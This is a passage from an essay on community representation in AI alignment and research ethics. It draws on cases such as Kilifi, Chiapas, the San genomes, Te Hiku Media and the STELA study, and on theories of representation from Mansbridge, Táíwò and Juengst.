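The scheme reserves consent for communities with a legitimate political authority because of the fourth step. Unlike consultation, a yes or no on a group's behalf binds people who took no part in the decision. Nurses' unions and professional associations, for example, could tell a developer what nurses think of a model that gives medical advice, but a union's approval of the model would not commit nurses who never joined.

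Some governments cannot speak for every community within their borders, as *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* accepts. The article considers a trial that enrols gay men or sex workers in a country that stigmatises them. A health official's approval would hardly count as those groups' own consent.

Researchers can seek a group's consent as well as that of its members. According to *A qualitative study using traditional community assemblies to investigate community perspectives*, people in western Kenya widely approved of letting a *baraza* (a traditional public assembly) review research proposals. The study suggests asking the assembly first and each participant afterwards. Experts interviewed for *Consent Requirements for Testing Health Policies* disagreed about how far representatives could decide alone. Most of those in Germany would let elected representatives approve an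 experiment whose benefits outweighed its risks. Those in Tanzania preferred that leaders and residents consent together, to limit the influence of politicians.

Weijer and Emanuel's scheme ties protection to the institutions a community has, which may be a poor guide to what the community needs. If a colonial power abolished a people's councils, that people may have nobody who can give or refuse consent. It would then get less protection than a neighbour whose councils survived, although it probably has more reason to want protection.

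### How communities get representatives

Many communities that researchers consult have no government of their own, so health researchers set up community advisory boards, standing groups of members who advise on a study. Some ways of choosing board members give the community more say than others.

Researchers often choose the members of a community advisory board themselves. Newman, Andrews and colleagues (2011) describe in *Community Advisory Boards in Community-Based Participatory Research* how their centre in South Carolina did this. The organisers listed local organisations with their reputations, resources and possible conflicts of interest, then screened candidates by telephone and interview and invited those who seemed a good fit. But in a diabetes coalition that worked with the centre, each organisation selected its own representative, and a newcomer needed an invitation from a partner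 and the approval of 70% of current members. Under this arrangement researchers don't choose the representatives, but people outside the coalition have no vote.

Simwinga, Porter and Bond (2018), in *Who is answerable to whom?*, studied two boards in Lusaka, Zambia, one for an HIV study and the other for a tuberculosis study. Researchers set the membership criteria for both and gave most weight to literacy and education, since members had to understand the research. Local health committees and clinic managers helped pick the members, and some organisations nominated people who met the criteria. All five members of the HIV board had finished secondary school, and four had been to college. Residents had no vote, and few knew that the boards existed. Some alleged that the places went to volunteers on good terms with the clinic managers.

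In a project on malaria and bilharzia in rural South Africa and Zimbabwe, the communities chose the members of the project's boards. Musesengwa and Chimbari (2017), in *Experiences of community members and researchers on community engagement*, report that residents later thought the project's liaison officers, who had come through a health department or the research team, duplicated the boards' work. The researchers moved the officers into an advisory role. People from both communities generally spoke well of the process, though one of the two evaluators was the project's leader.

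According to one interview from Gwanda, the Zimbabwean site, an elected councillor had hesitated to let the researchers in for fear that residents would blame the councillor if the researchers did something wrong. An anonymous annotator doesn't have to worry that residents will hold them accountable, and so has less reason to ask a developer awkward questions.

*Engaging Communities to Strengthen Research Ethics in Low-Income Settings* (Kamuya, Marsh and colleagues, 2013) describes how the research programme in Kilifi, Kenya, set up a network of 140 representatives after surveying local associations. Associations nominated the representatives in 11 locations and chiefs nominated them in three. The programme then presented the nominees at public meetings, where residents could reject them. Residents endorsed all the associations' nominees but rejected three of the chiefs' nominees, because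 they lived elsewhere or the chiefs had not chosen them openly. The residents then elected replacements.

The publicly endorsed representatives were not typical of the district. All of them had been to school, compared with 42% of residents, though children, who were nearly half the population, lower the figure for residents. None reported following a traditional religion, compared with 24% of residents. People without schooling were less likely to join an association, and associations were less likely to nominate those who did.

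For the next round, the programme dropped the associations and held elections at 43 public meetings, attended by an average of 250 people. Total attendance was less than a tenth of the number of residents aged 15 or over, based on the earlier population figures. Residents elected 172 people, half of them women. The programme's staff believed that these representatives resembled their neighbours more closely in literacy and religion, but had not yet analysed the data, and they expected the poorest and least literate to remain underrepresented. Even so, the elections seem to have improved both authorisation and resemblance, which people often treat as rival aims.

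Residents did not always trust the representatives they had chosen. Some expected them to obtain medicine or treatment. Others accused them of selling out to an institution that was rumoured to have links to devil worship. One representative said people complained that he never visited them to teach them about research, and warned that they would not accept him at the next election. Residents were judging representatives on a task that the programme had deliberately left out of the role because it wanted representatives who could criticise it independently.

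Some communities run their own research review boards. *Characteristics of research review boards in the context of community-academic settings* (Wilczek, Nordsletten and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 boards, mostly based at universities, that review research for its effects on communities. The few run by communities had no academic members. One such board, in Flint, Michigan, operates under a partnership of local organisations. Community-run boards can choose their own members and rules, and they don't have to wait for a study to create them.

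An Indigenous nation can give such a board legal authority. Researchers need approval from the Navajo Nation's research review board before working on Navajo land and again before publishing. In 2002 the nation also declared a moratorium on genetic research within its territory. This ruled out studies there even with Navajo people who would have volunteered, a decision that a sample of willing individuals could not have made.

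### What a vote changes

Elections cost more than invitations, so their benefits to the community matter. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) compared ballots with meetings in 49 Indonesian villages that were applying for money to build things such as roads and wells. Each village proposed one general project and one chosen by women. In 32 villages, representatives of the hamlets, the small settlements that make up a village, decided at meetings. A typical meeting drew about 48 people, and the villages averaged 2,200 inhabitants. Olken randomly assigned the other 17 villages to hold a ballot of all adults, with a separate ballot for the women's project. Turnout averaged 79%.

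The ballots did not change the type of general project that villages chose, but they tended to move the project towards smaller and more central hamlets. They had a larger effect on the women's project, which became 14 percentage points more likely to go to the poorest hamlet, according to *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods in Indonesia*, a summary by the poverty research centre J-PAL. The type of women's project also moved closer to what village leaders wanted, although the evidence for that shift is weaker.

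People's opinion of the result changed much more. In villages that held ballots, the share of people who said the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, and satisfaction with the programme was 13 points higher. People were also 17 points more likely to say they would contribute labour, money or food. Satisfaction rose even for the general project, and the increase remained after Olken controlled for which project was chosen. Approval of the village head and of Indonesia's president did not change, so the ballots had not simply made people happier with government in general.

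This supports giving communities a vote, but it counts against relying on chosen representatives alone. The hamlets had selected representatives for the village meetings, and people were less satisfied with the representatives' decisions than with a direct vote. A council that negotiates principles with a developer might therefore do well to put them to a community vote.

The options on the ballot also matter. In both groups of villages, hamlet meetings had drawn up the list of options, and Olken suspects that poor women had little say in those meetings. They could vote for a project near their homes but had less influence over what kind of project it was. The same problem could arise if a developer wrote five principles and let a community pick one. Members might like the result better because they had voted, even if all five principles suited the developer, so their satisfaction would be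 weak evidence of legitimacy.

### The Maya project in Chiapas

A community's right to choose its representatives is hardest to apply when people disagree about which community has the right. In 1998 a five-year project began in the highlands of Chiapas, in southern Mexico, to look for new medicines among plants that Maya healers used. It also promised conservation and economic growth. According to *NGOs and the process of prior informed consent in bioprospecting research*, three US government agencies funded the project, and the partners were an American university, a Mexican research institute and a small British pharmaceutical company. The director, Brent Berlin, was an anthropologist who had studied local knowledge of plants for decades.

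Researchers needed the prior informed consent of "the community" before they could collect plants. Berlin and his wife and colleague, Elois Ann Berlin, held that this meant the local communities where they worked. In *Community Autonomy and the Maya ICBG Project in Chiapas, Mexico*, they argue that international, national and local law recognises these communities' right to make agreements about their own resources. Organisations of Maya healers and an international campaign group objected that the knowledge belonged to many more people than had agreed to share it, and accused the project of biopiracy, the taking of biological resources or knowledge without proper permission.

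The anthropologist Nigh (2002) explains in *Maya Medicine in the Biological Gaze* why neither side could name a body with authority over the whole matter. In Mexican law, an Indigenous community with communal land has a fixed boundary, a list of household heads and an assembly that decides how people may use the land. The assembly clearly has the authority to decide whether a botanist may pick a plant there. But the same medicinal plants grow across the region, and several Maya peoples share the knowledge of how to use them. If one assembly allowed someone to commercialise that knowledge, it would be giving away something that its neighbours also held.

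There was no larger Maya body to ask. The roughly six million people whom scholars call Maya speak some 29 languages, and Nigh notes that none of them used that name for themselves until late in the twentieth century. Even within a single village, religion, politics and migration had divided people's loyalties. The healers' organisations could speak for their members, but the Highland Maya had not voted to give them authority to refuse for everyone.

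The project closed in 2001. *Bio "Gold" Rush in Chiapas on Hold* reports that the Berlins maintained that "the real losers are the Highland Maya communities themselves". They had a point, since communities that wanted to take part lost the chance because people they had not chosen objected. But letting each community decide alone would have allowed a single willing village to hand over everyone's knowledge, and the others could not have reversed that by refusing later. When several groups hold something jointly and have no common institution, any rule overrides some group's right to decide.

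The case shows that an institution has authority only over certain subjects. An assembly's power over land does not cover shared knowledge, and a bishop's authority over doctrine does not obviously cover how a model should answer a Catholic who asks about divorce law. A developer therefore has to ask what an institution has authority over, as well as whom it represents.

### The San genomes

The San, the hunter-gatherer peoples of southern Africa, had an organisation that crossed local boundaries. In 2010 Schuster, Miller and colleagues published *Complete Khoisan and Bantu genomes from southern Africa*, which reported the whole genome of one San man from Namibia, the protein-coding parts of three others' genomes, and the genome of Archbishop Desmond Tutu. The four San men, all elders, had each given consent on video, and the Namibian government had approved the work.

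A regional San network, the Working Group of Indigenous Minorities in Southern Africa, objected that the researchers had not consulted San leaders, who also considered some of the published material private and demeaning. The researchers replied that they had the men's consent and had met the government's requirements, and they did not accept that they had also needed the leaders' permission. Roger Chennells, a lawyer who advised San organisations, and the San leader Andries Steenkamp recount the dispute in *International Genomics Research Involving the San People* (2018).

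A man's genome belongs to him in a way that a people's knowledge of plants does not belong to any one healer, and forbidding him to share it would require a strong reason. But his genome also reveals things about his relatives, and the researchers presented their results as findings about the San. The men could consent to the use of their own blood, but it is much less clear that they could consent to a published account of their people. The regional network's authority to consent to such an account depended on whether the men's own communities had authorised it to speak for them. Neither the videos nor the government's approval could show whether they had.

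In 2017 the South African San Council issued the San Code of Research Ethics, asking researchers for respect, honesty, justice and fairness, and care. The Code also sets out a process, managed by the Council, that runs from the first idea for a study to its publication. It is not a law, and it came from three San communities in South Africa, so it might not have settled a dispute about men in Namibia. But researchers now know in advance whom to ask, so a developer who wants San judgements on how a model describes San history can no longer claim there was nobody to approach.

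### Control over data in AI

Indigenous groups have started to apply similar rules to the data behind AI models. Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five *iwi*, or tribes. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences so it could build software to transcribe the language. About 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days, as MIT Technology Review reported in *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022).

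Te Hiku Media kept control of the recordings instead of selling them or making them freely available. Its licence draws on *kaitiakitanga*, a Māori idea of guardianship, and allows outsiders to use the data only in ways that benefit Māori. Individuals decided whether to be recorded, and an organisation with ties to the tribes decides how the recordings are used. This avoids the problem in the San case, where individual consent had to cover both decisions.

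The arrangement protects the archive better than the language. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper partly on Māori audio from the internet, and Te Hiku Media had no way to stop it. A broadcaster belonging to five tribes also can't decide for all the others that share the language. As with the plants in Chiapas, a group can set terms for what it holds but has little power over what it shares with many other people.

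The CARE principles extend this approach to any data about Indigenous peoples. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, released them in 2019, and Carroll, Garba and colleagues explain them in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2020). CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Advocates of open science had already urged researchers to make data easy to find and reuse. The CARE principles add that the people the data is about should benefit from that reuse and have authority over it.

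CARE's principle of authority to control would give a community more power over alignment data than most annotation contracts do. Suppose a developer pays Māori annotators to compare answers about burial customs. Under an ordinary contract, the developer owns the comparisons and can use them to train any later model. Under CARE, a Māori body would have a say in whether the developer could collect the comparisons, who could see them and whether they could be used to train another model. The principles do not specify which body should have that say when a tribe, a national organisation and a family all claim the right.

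Queer in AI, a volunteer network of queer researchers, is a different sort of institution, since it has no territory, membership roll or legal powers. It rejects formal hierarchy in favour of decentralised organising, runs workshops at AI conferences and helps queer students pay for graduate school applications. In 2021 it stopped accepting money from Google in protest at how the company had treated Timnit Gebru and other employees. *Queer in AI: A Case Study in Community-Led Participatory AI* (2023), written by its organisers, describes the network and discusses where it has fallen short of its own principles of participation.

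That refusal shows that a self-organised group can take a position and accept the consequences, which a pool of annotators cannot do. But Queer in AI's authority comes from the people who take part, most of whom work or study in AI. A gay bus driver in Manila did not join it and has no practical way to influence it. A developer can reasonably treat its advice as the considered view of queer AI researchers, which is useful but much narrower than the view of queer people in general.

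### Communities without institutions

Few of the communities that interest developers have a government like the Navajo Nation's. Some Indigenous peoples, most towns and some faiths have governing bodies, and workers and patients often have associations. People who share a dialect or a diagnosis may have neither. In countries that criminalise homosexuality, gay people may be unable to register an association or meet in public to elect representatives. If developers consulted only communities with institutions, they would leave out some of the people whom a model's mistakes could hurt most.

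A developer could pay to set up elected representatives where a community has none, as the Kilifi programme did. But an election among people with epilepsy would first need a list of voters, which brings back the dispute over who belongs. The representatives would also owe their positions to the company they were supposed to question. A developer could reduce that dependence by giving the money to an independent body and letting the community write the representatives' job description, but it would still take years to find out whether members accepted the representatives.

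A national epilepsy charity can speak for its members if they authorise it to, and it can set conditions on any data they supply, including a right to withdraw it. These powers are useful, but they don't make the charity a government for everyone with epilepsy. Developers may also be tempted to treat it as one, because it is prominent, easy to contact and may be glad to help. If the charity approves a model's answers about seizures, most people with epilepsy have still not been asked.

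## The case for people with direct experience

A charity's chair and its medical advisers might approve an answer that urges someone newly diagnosed with epilepsy to tell their employer at once. A warehouse worker who lost a job after disclosing their epilepsy would want the model to first explain the legal protections and the risks of disclosure. The worker holds no office and may not be typical of people with epilepsy, but can see a fault in the answer that the chair and the doctors missed.

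Some harms are visible mainly to the people who suffer them. On this view, people are qualified to speak about such a harm because they know about it, and they don't gain that knowledge by winning an election or resembling the average member. The idea comes from standpoint epistemology, a theory about how social position affects what people know. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò (2020) gives a textbook summary in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*: knowledge depends on social position, marginalised people are better placed to gain some kinds of it, and research should take account of both facts. The claim is fairly modest. Wheelchair users learn which buildings have steps because they have to, while people who walk can go years without noticing, but this doesn't mean that wheelchair users know more about buildings in general.

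Outsiders can pick up some of this knowledge by reading. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) imagines a Romanian boy who asks an AI system for male role models and gets the dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu. A Romanian would catch the mistake immediately, but so would an outsider who had read some Romanian history. The case for insiders is much stronger when nobody has written the harm down, or when the people who know about it won't tell an outsider.

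### When a group needs its own members

The political theorist Jane Mansbridge (1999) answers the question in her title, *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, with a "contingent yes". On her account, shared experience matters much more when an assembly deliberates than when it aggregates. When it aggregates, it settles a conflict by counting votes, and a right-handed legislator who fears losing left-handers' support can vote for their interests perfectly well. When it deliberates, it tries to work out what the problems are, and a left-handed member discussing the design of surgical instruments will probably raise points that would not occur to the others.

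This is a problem for preference data, because choosing between two answers is closer to voting than to deliberating. If the warehouse worker prefers answer B, the record doesn't show whether they liked its advice about employers, its tone or its length. A developer that recruits people for their experience but collects only their choices loses much of what it recruited them for.

Mansbridge lists mistrust between a group and people who have dominated it among the conditions under which the group gains most from having its own members speak. People who share an experience can often understand each other quickly and say things they would keep from an outsider. She cites research by Claudine Gay, who found that African Americans were more likely to contact their representative in Congress if the representative was also African American. Elizabeth Haynes repeated the study with women and found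 no such effect, so the benefit seems to depend on how deep the mistrust is.

Mistrust can also make people turn down help. In 1970 Birch Bayh was arguably the Senate's strongest supporter of the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have written equality between the sexes into the US constitution. He suggested a wording modelled on an existing amendment about race, but campaigners rejected it as too weak. They distrusted Bayh, and a young man on his staff had reportedly called them "hysterical". Mansbridge thinks a woman senator might have persuaded them to accept such a wording, and that doing so would very probably have got the amendment ratified. Nobody can test that, but the mechanism is plausible. A trans person might tell a trans interviewer exactly why a model's answer was humiliating but give a company employee a polite half-answer. If so, it matters who asks the questions as well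 as who answers them.

Another condition is that a group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning an issue is so new that candidates have taken no position on it and parties have not organised around it. Voters can't choose a representative by platform on such an issue, so they do well to choose someone likely to react as they would. In 1993 the US senator Jesse Helms attached an amendment to an unrelated bill to renew the patent on a United Daughters of the Confederacy design that included the Confederate flag. Mansbridge believes the amendment would have passed unnoticed without Carol Moseley-Braun, then the only Black senator. Moseley-Braun had almost certainly never campaigned on the subject, but she objected, and enough senators changed their minds to defeat the amendment.

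Many questions about AI models are uncrystallized in this sense. Few associations of autistic people will have a policy on how a chatbot should talk to someone who was just diagnosed at 50, but an autistic person who went through it may see at once what is wrong with an answer. Still, Moseley-Braun had won an election, and she succeeded by persuading colleagues who were free to ignore her. Her case supports including people with experience among those who decide much more than it supports letting experience replace a vote.

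Mansbridge's remaining conditions are that society once treated the group as unfit to govern and that its members now see the institution as having little legitimacy. In those circumstances, visible members in office can change what others think the group can do and make its members feel included. Anonymous annotators cannot have this effect because nobody sees them, but members of a public panel might.

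Membership doesn't guarantee that someone will speak up for the group. Mansbridge cites Irene Diamond's study of New Hampshire, which had a higher share of women legislators than any other state. The legislature paid its members $200 a year in 1972 and attracted many older homemakers who didn't want a political career. Most of the women did not see themselves as acting for women.

### How insiders' judgements differ

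If experience gives people knowledge, insiders and outsiders should sometimes judge the same material differently. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, describes a study by Patton and colleagues in which students and community members labelled Twitter posts from vulnerable populations in Chicago. The community members flagged more of the posts as aggressive. Munir and colleagues write that the students underestimated the aggression, and that the community members' labels came from a wish to protect their own communities.

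Community members may have recognised threats in slang that the students could not read, or they may have flagged doubtful posts to be safe because they cared more about missing a real threat. Either would be a good reason for a developer to consult them, but only the first would show that they understood the posts better. To confirm it, someone would have to compare the labels with other evidence, such as what the people who wrote the posts meant or whether a fight followed. The same ambiguity affects another finding in the review, that annotators are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own race.

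Insiders do not always see more harm than outsiders do. In *Data, Annotation, and Meaning-Making* (2024), Rifat, Safir and colleagues studied six Bangladeshi annotators, three Hindu and three Muslim, who had labelled 6,046 Bangla comments on YouTube videos about violent incidents in Bangladesh and the Indian state of West Bengal. The annotators scored each comment from 0 (peaceful) to 4 (a call to kill or attack). One comment told a female journalist to wear a hijab. A Muslim woman gave it a 3, explaining that what she wore was her own right, as though the comment had been addressed to her. But Muslim annotators rated some comments offensive to Hindus as more violent than the Hindu annotators did. Rifat and colleagues suspect that the Muslims were overcompensating to be fair. The Hindus may also have heard such remarks so often that they scored them lower.

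Belonging to a faith did not make these annotators experts on it. All six came from the same university's computer science department. One described searching the web for unfamiliar Islamic terms and checking one or two sites, and the project consulted no Hindu or Muslim scholars. Its leaders took most of their categories from a 1990 paper on cultural violence and included none for faith, although they had chosen the videos because of religious conflict. So when annotators noticed something about a comment because of their religious background, they could record it only as a number from 0 to 4. On more than 1,200 comments, at least one annotator disagreed with the rest, and the leaders generally went with the majority.

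Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *STELA*, gave participants room to explain themselves. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, wanted rules for chatbots from groups with a history of marginalisation in the United States. They recruited 44 people for eight online focus groups: 12 women, 11 African Americans, 12 Southeast Asians and nine Latino people. The process had four stages:

1. Experts on hate speech listed themes relevant to each group. The researchers then had one chatbot provoke another into conversations on those themes and picked examples that seemed neither harmless nor plainly toxic.
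2. Participants rated the examples alone, discussed them for 90 minutes with a moderator and rated them again.
3. Two researchers turned the participants' objections and suggestions into 38 rules.
4. Outside experts checked that the rules were faithful to what participants had said.

In one example, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked a chatbot about a doctoral scholarship and was told that after five years in industry the user was "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant in the Southeast Asian group worried that an answer like this would discourage people who already found cost an obstacle. In another example, a chatbot blamed the shortage of African Americans in technology on unequal access to computers and the internet. A participant called this partly correct but said it ignored the poorer services that states provide to Black schools. A filter for insults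 would miss both problems because they concern what the answers assume or leave out.

Bergman and colleagues compared the 38 rules with those that developers had written for Anthropic's Claude (the 2023 list), DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They sorted the rules into ten categories, and a rule could belong to more than one. For each set of rules, the table shows seven of the categories, each as a share of all the category labels they assigned to that set.

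| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% | 10.6% |
| Honesty | 15.9% | 20.8% | 0% | 10.6% |
| Impartiality | 0% | 4.2% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Helpfulness | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 19.1% |
| Humility | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% | 12.8% |
| Factual accuracy | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 10.6% |
| Respect for rights | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 0% |

The participants apparently wanted fair, well-sourced and modest answers more than they wanted protection from offensive ones, which a developer might not have guessed. But the method may explain part of this difference, because the researchers had removed the most toxic conversations to spare participants, who therefore had less reason to ask for rules against toxicity. No group without experience of marginalisation discussed the same examples, and such a group might also have asked for sources, so it is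 hard to say how much of the difference comes from that experience.

Rules that only one group raised are better evidence of special knowledge. African American participants did not want the model to infer race from skin colour, and Latino participants objected to the term "illegal aliens". But the experts had already named the use of "illegals" for Latino people as a theme, so outsiders who had studied the subject knew about some of these harms. People with direct experience can find gaps in a list of rules, but they also miss some topics. These participants produced no rules about privacy or other human rights, which two of the developers' lists covered.

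### Asking annotators what their judgement rests on

Developers usually record an annotator's background once, as a set of demographic labels. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) instead asked about it at each judgement. Thirty crowd workers rated the fairness of two advertisements, one for a secretarial job and one for a beauty product. They then highlighted the passages that had influenced them, tagged each with the parts of their identity that seemed relevant and explained why. Five also gave interviews.

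The relevant part of a person's identity depended on the text. One Black woman tagged her objection to the job advertisement with her gender. She also objected to the beauty advertisement, which she thought treated darker skin as inferior, and tagged that objection with her ethnicity. A developer that had classified her only by gender or only by ethnicity would have misunderstood one of her answers.

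Some workers relied on imagination, including a man who had never experienced discrimination in hiring but said he could easily put himself in the place of someone who had. Others noticed the limits of their imagination. One woman admitted that she tended to overlook the needs of disabled people. Some workers changed their judgements on reflection. Another woman rated the job advertisement "very fair" but later realised that its demand for native English speakers could exclude bilingual people who were perfectly fluent.

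Arzberger and colleagues chose texts full of obvious cues about fairness and had no comparison group that skipped the reflection, so they could not measure whether it improved people's judgements. The reflection clearly had drawbacks, though. One interviewee found it emotional to recall childhood experiences, and some participants withdrew by writing almost nothing, including one whose entire explanation was the word "Women". The task took 32 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour, or about £4.80, which is little for describing one's worst experiences.

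### Who reaches the room

Táíwò accepts that social position affects knowledge but objects to the habit of deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group happens to be present. He begins with Helen, a freelance journalist who offered him a story she had dropped because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". Táíwò is Black, but he was a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. He writes that they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together if he had.

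Táíwò argues that people usually need education, connections and money to get into rooms where they can influence institutions. The people who suffer most from an injustice are the least likely to have these, and many are in prison, out of work or without internet access. Members of the group who do reach the room therefore tend to differ from the rest in ways that matter. If everyone there defers to them because they share the group's label, the group's most advantaged members gain control of its agenda and resources, which he calls elite capture.

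He uses his own background as an example. Since 1965, US immigration law has favoured skilled workers such as his parents, so Nigerian Americans are unusually well educated. About 112,000 of them have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. A developer in San Francisco that wants a Nigerian view of its model can easily find one of the 112,000, perhaps among its own staff. That person may be an excellent adviser, but they won't have learned much from being Nigerian in California about how the model's medical advice would work in a village without a clinic.

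The studies of insiders also underrepresent people who are poor or excluded. The annotators of religious violence were all computer science students, and the STELA participants had to speak fluent English and join a video call. The researchers will still have learned about some harms, since a well-paid lawyer can suffer racism too, but they are most likely to have missed harms that come from poverty and exclusion.

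Táíwò also argues that deference lets people avoid responsibility, because they can attribute a decision to the person they listened to. A company could likewise blame a panel that approved a bad answer. He also objects to the assumption that suffering educates people. "Oppression is not a prep school", he writes, and pain can leave people short-sighted and self-absorbed. Standpoint theorists themselves hold that an oppressed position only makes knowledge possible, and that people have to work to achieve it.

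Táíwò's example of that work is Flint, Michigan, where officials switched the city to a new water source in April 2014. Within about a month, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled alarming. The state's environmental department, which had 50 trained scientists, maintained that the water was safe. Residents then worked with independent scientists and gave their neighbours sampling kits. The results showed that the department's report, which had left out two contaminated samples, was false. Residents had noticed the harm long before officials admitted it, but they needed a laboratory to prove that the water contained lead. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch was Black, like many of the people it poisoned, but that resemblance did not help them.

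### Choosing among a group's members

If being a member isn't enough, a developer needs a way to choose between members. Dovi (2002) pointed out that theorists had explained why disadvantaged groups should have representatives from their own ranks without saying which members would be best. In *Preferable Descriptive Representatives*, she judges candidates by whether they have strong mutual relationships with the group's dispossessed subgroups, roughly its worst-off members.

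Suppose a developer can invite either the director of a research foundation or a woman who runs a support group at a free clinic, and both have epilepsy. Dovi's test requires a mutual relationship, so it favours the woman from the clinic, provided that patients there know her and tell her things. The director may have read every survey of poor patients, but if those patients have never heard of the director, they have no way to correct what the director says about them.

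The test answers part of Táíwò's objection, because it depends on a speaker's ties to people outside the room, but it is hard to apply. A developer can read a candidate's CV much more easily than it can find out whether patients trust the candidate, and the worst-off people may be so isolated that nobody has strong ties to them. Mansbridge's *Contingent Yes Revisited* (2023) cites Dovi for the point that which representative is preferable depends on context. Someone with close ties to patients who can't afford medication might have little to say about how a model should talk to frightened parents.

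A better response to Táíwò is to include several members of a group instead of looking for the single right one. Mansbridge accepts that in theory one speaker is enough to bring a group's perspective into a discussion, but she argues that in practice a group needs several. They develop ideas together, feel freer to voice unpopular views, and show other participants how varied the group is when they disagree. Having only one speaker also encourages essentialism, the belief that all members of a group share some defining nature. Mansbridge mentions a commission in Illinois that debated a law making men accused of rape prove that the woman had consented. Black women had particular reasons to be wary of the change, given the history of lynching and the racism of many police forces. Only one of the commission's 16 members was a Black woman, and Mansbridge could not tell whether the members had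 discussed those concerns.

Finding a harm takes far fewer people than measuring how common it is. If 20% of a community would spot a particular fault in a model's answer, 12 members chosen independently have about a 93% chance ($1-0.8^{12}$) of finding it, though they would give only a very rough estimate of how many members it affects. But that figure holds only if the choices are independent. If the fault harms only people who can't get to a neurologist, and all 12 came through a neurologists' mailing list, the chance may be close to zero, and inviting another 12 from the same list won't improve it. For epilepsy, a developer would want people whose medication works and people whose doesn't, people who have lost a driving licence or a job, and people it can reach only by telephone or through a clinic.

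A developer does best to treat what these people say as evidence, in Coyne's sense, and not as a mandate. The warehouse worker's story is enough to show that the advice about employers may be dangerous, even if the worker's case is unusual. The developer can then ask other people with epilepsy whether the same thing happened to them and ask an employment lawyer what protection they had. The worker may have been wrong about the reason for the dismissal, and a developer that had promised to defer to people with direct experience would find it hard even to raise that possibility.

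A developer can also ignore evidence, and marginalised people have good reason to expect this. Bergman and colleagues note that women and people of colour in the United States routinely have their accounts of their own lives played down or dismissed. A developer that rejects such testimony should therefore be able to say what evidence outweighed it.

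## The case that no one can speak for the group

A sceptic would say that random samples, elected councils and people with direct experience do not speak for Muslims or autistic people, because neither group can make decisions as a group and so has no decision to pass on. A developer could still learn something from each of these sources about how a model should answer Muslims or autistic people.

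A careful version of this argument comes from genetics. In the 1990s some writers held that scientists who study a population's genes should get the population's permission as well as each participant's. Juengst (1998), in *Groups as Gatekeepers to Genomic Research*, rejected the idea as "conceptually confusing, morally hazardous, and practically useless". The argument has four steps:

1. Population geneticists study demes, which are roughly sets of people who tend to have children with one another. Nobody can identify a deme before the research begins, so nobody can ask its permission in advance.
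2. A deme has no moral standing as a group, so researchers would not owe it a say even if they could find it.
3. Researchers could ask a social group that does have moral standing, such as a tribe or a faith, to stand in for the deme.
4. This would unfairly expose the stand-in to risks, and its approval in advance could not protect it from them.

Juengst concludes that geneticists need to avoid targeting social groups or find another way to protect them. Otherwise, individuals may have to protect the groups they care about, and scientists may have to warn participants of this.

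Asking a group for consent may do harm by making a doubtful boundary look like a scientific fact. Mitchell and Happe (2000), in *Defining the Subject of Consent in DNA Research*, describe critics' fear that scientists who approach a group as a single research subject encourage the public to believe that genes define the group.

### Testing the argument on Muslims and autistic people

Like researchers who study demes, developers begin with a label and hope it picks out the people who matter for their question. Suppose a model has to advise a Muslim with diabetes about fasting during Ramadan. People may disagree about what makes a good answer depending on their school of Islamic law, how ill they are, or whether they trust doctors more than clerics. The developer can't know which of these differences matters until it has asked, so "Muslims" may have been the wrong group to ask.

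The label "autistic people" has the same problem. Many autistic people may want blunt answers without figures of speech, but some won't, and plenty of people without a diagnosis will. Its definition can also change. In 2013 American psychiatrists merged Asperger's syndrome into autism, which changed who counted as autistic but not how anyone liked to be spoken to.

This part of the argument fails, however, when the label itself causes the harm. If a model describes Muslims as violent, it hurts people taken to be Muslim, including some Sikhs. If it tells employers that autistic people make poor colleagues, it hurts anyone known to have the diagnosis. In such cases the social group is close to the group being harmed, so its members are not speaking on behalf of a hidden population.

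The point about moral standing also applies poorly to groups such as Muslims and autistic people. They have suffered mistreatment for being Muslim or autistic, and many of them care what happens to others in their group. By contrast, people who prefer short answers have no claim as a group, and a developer that ignores them wrongs nobody in particular.

But moral standing doesn't give a group the means to decide. Montanaro's *Who Elected Oxfam?* lists the Muslim Council of Britain among people and organisations that claim to speak for others, with varying connections to them. The Council could not make commitments for a Muslim in Leicester who had never dealt with it, just as a monk could not make them for all Hindus. Weijer and Emanuel, who defend community protection, agree with the sceptic on this point. Their scheme would not require group consent from Muslims or autistic people, since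 neither group has a political authority.

The worry about hardened boundaries seems stronger for AI than for genetics, because a model acts on the boundary thousands of times a day. If ten autistic advisers approved the rule "use literal language with autistic users", a model trained on it might stop joking with anyone who mentions a diagnosis, including an autistic comedian who wants help with a script. If a panel of clerics approved a rule to answer Muslims from religious sources, a secular Muslim who asked about divorce law might get religious teaching instead of legal information. In both cases the developer could defend the rule by saying that the group had agreed to it.

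But a model learns many stereotypes from its pretraining text even if the developer consults nobody. The developer could reduce the risk of stereotyping by writing rules about needs instead of groups, such as "avoid idioms if the user asks for literal language". It could also train one model on each kind of rule and compare how the two models respond to people who mention a diagnosis.

Juengst's last step, that approval doesn't protect the group, is partly right about AI. If a Muslim panel refused to cooperate, the model would still answer questions about Islam, and if the panel approved, users could still ask for insulting stories. But a developer can change a rule, retrain the model or reopen the question with the panel, whereas a geneticist can't take back a published finding. So a single approval before any harm appears protects a group very little, but a continuing right to complain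 and get changes might protect it a good deal.

### Speaking for others and refusing to

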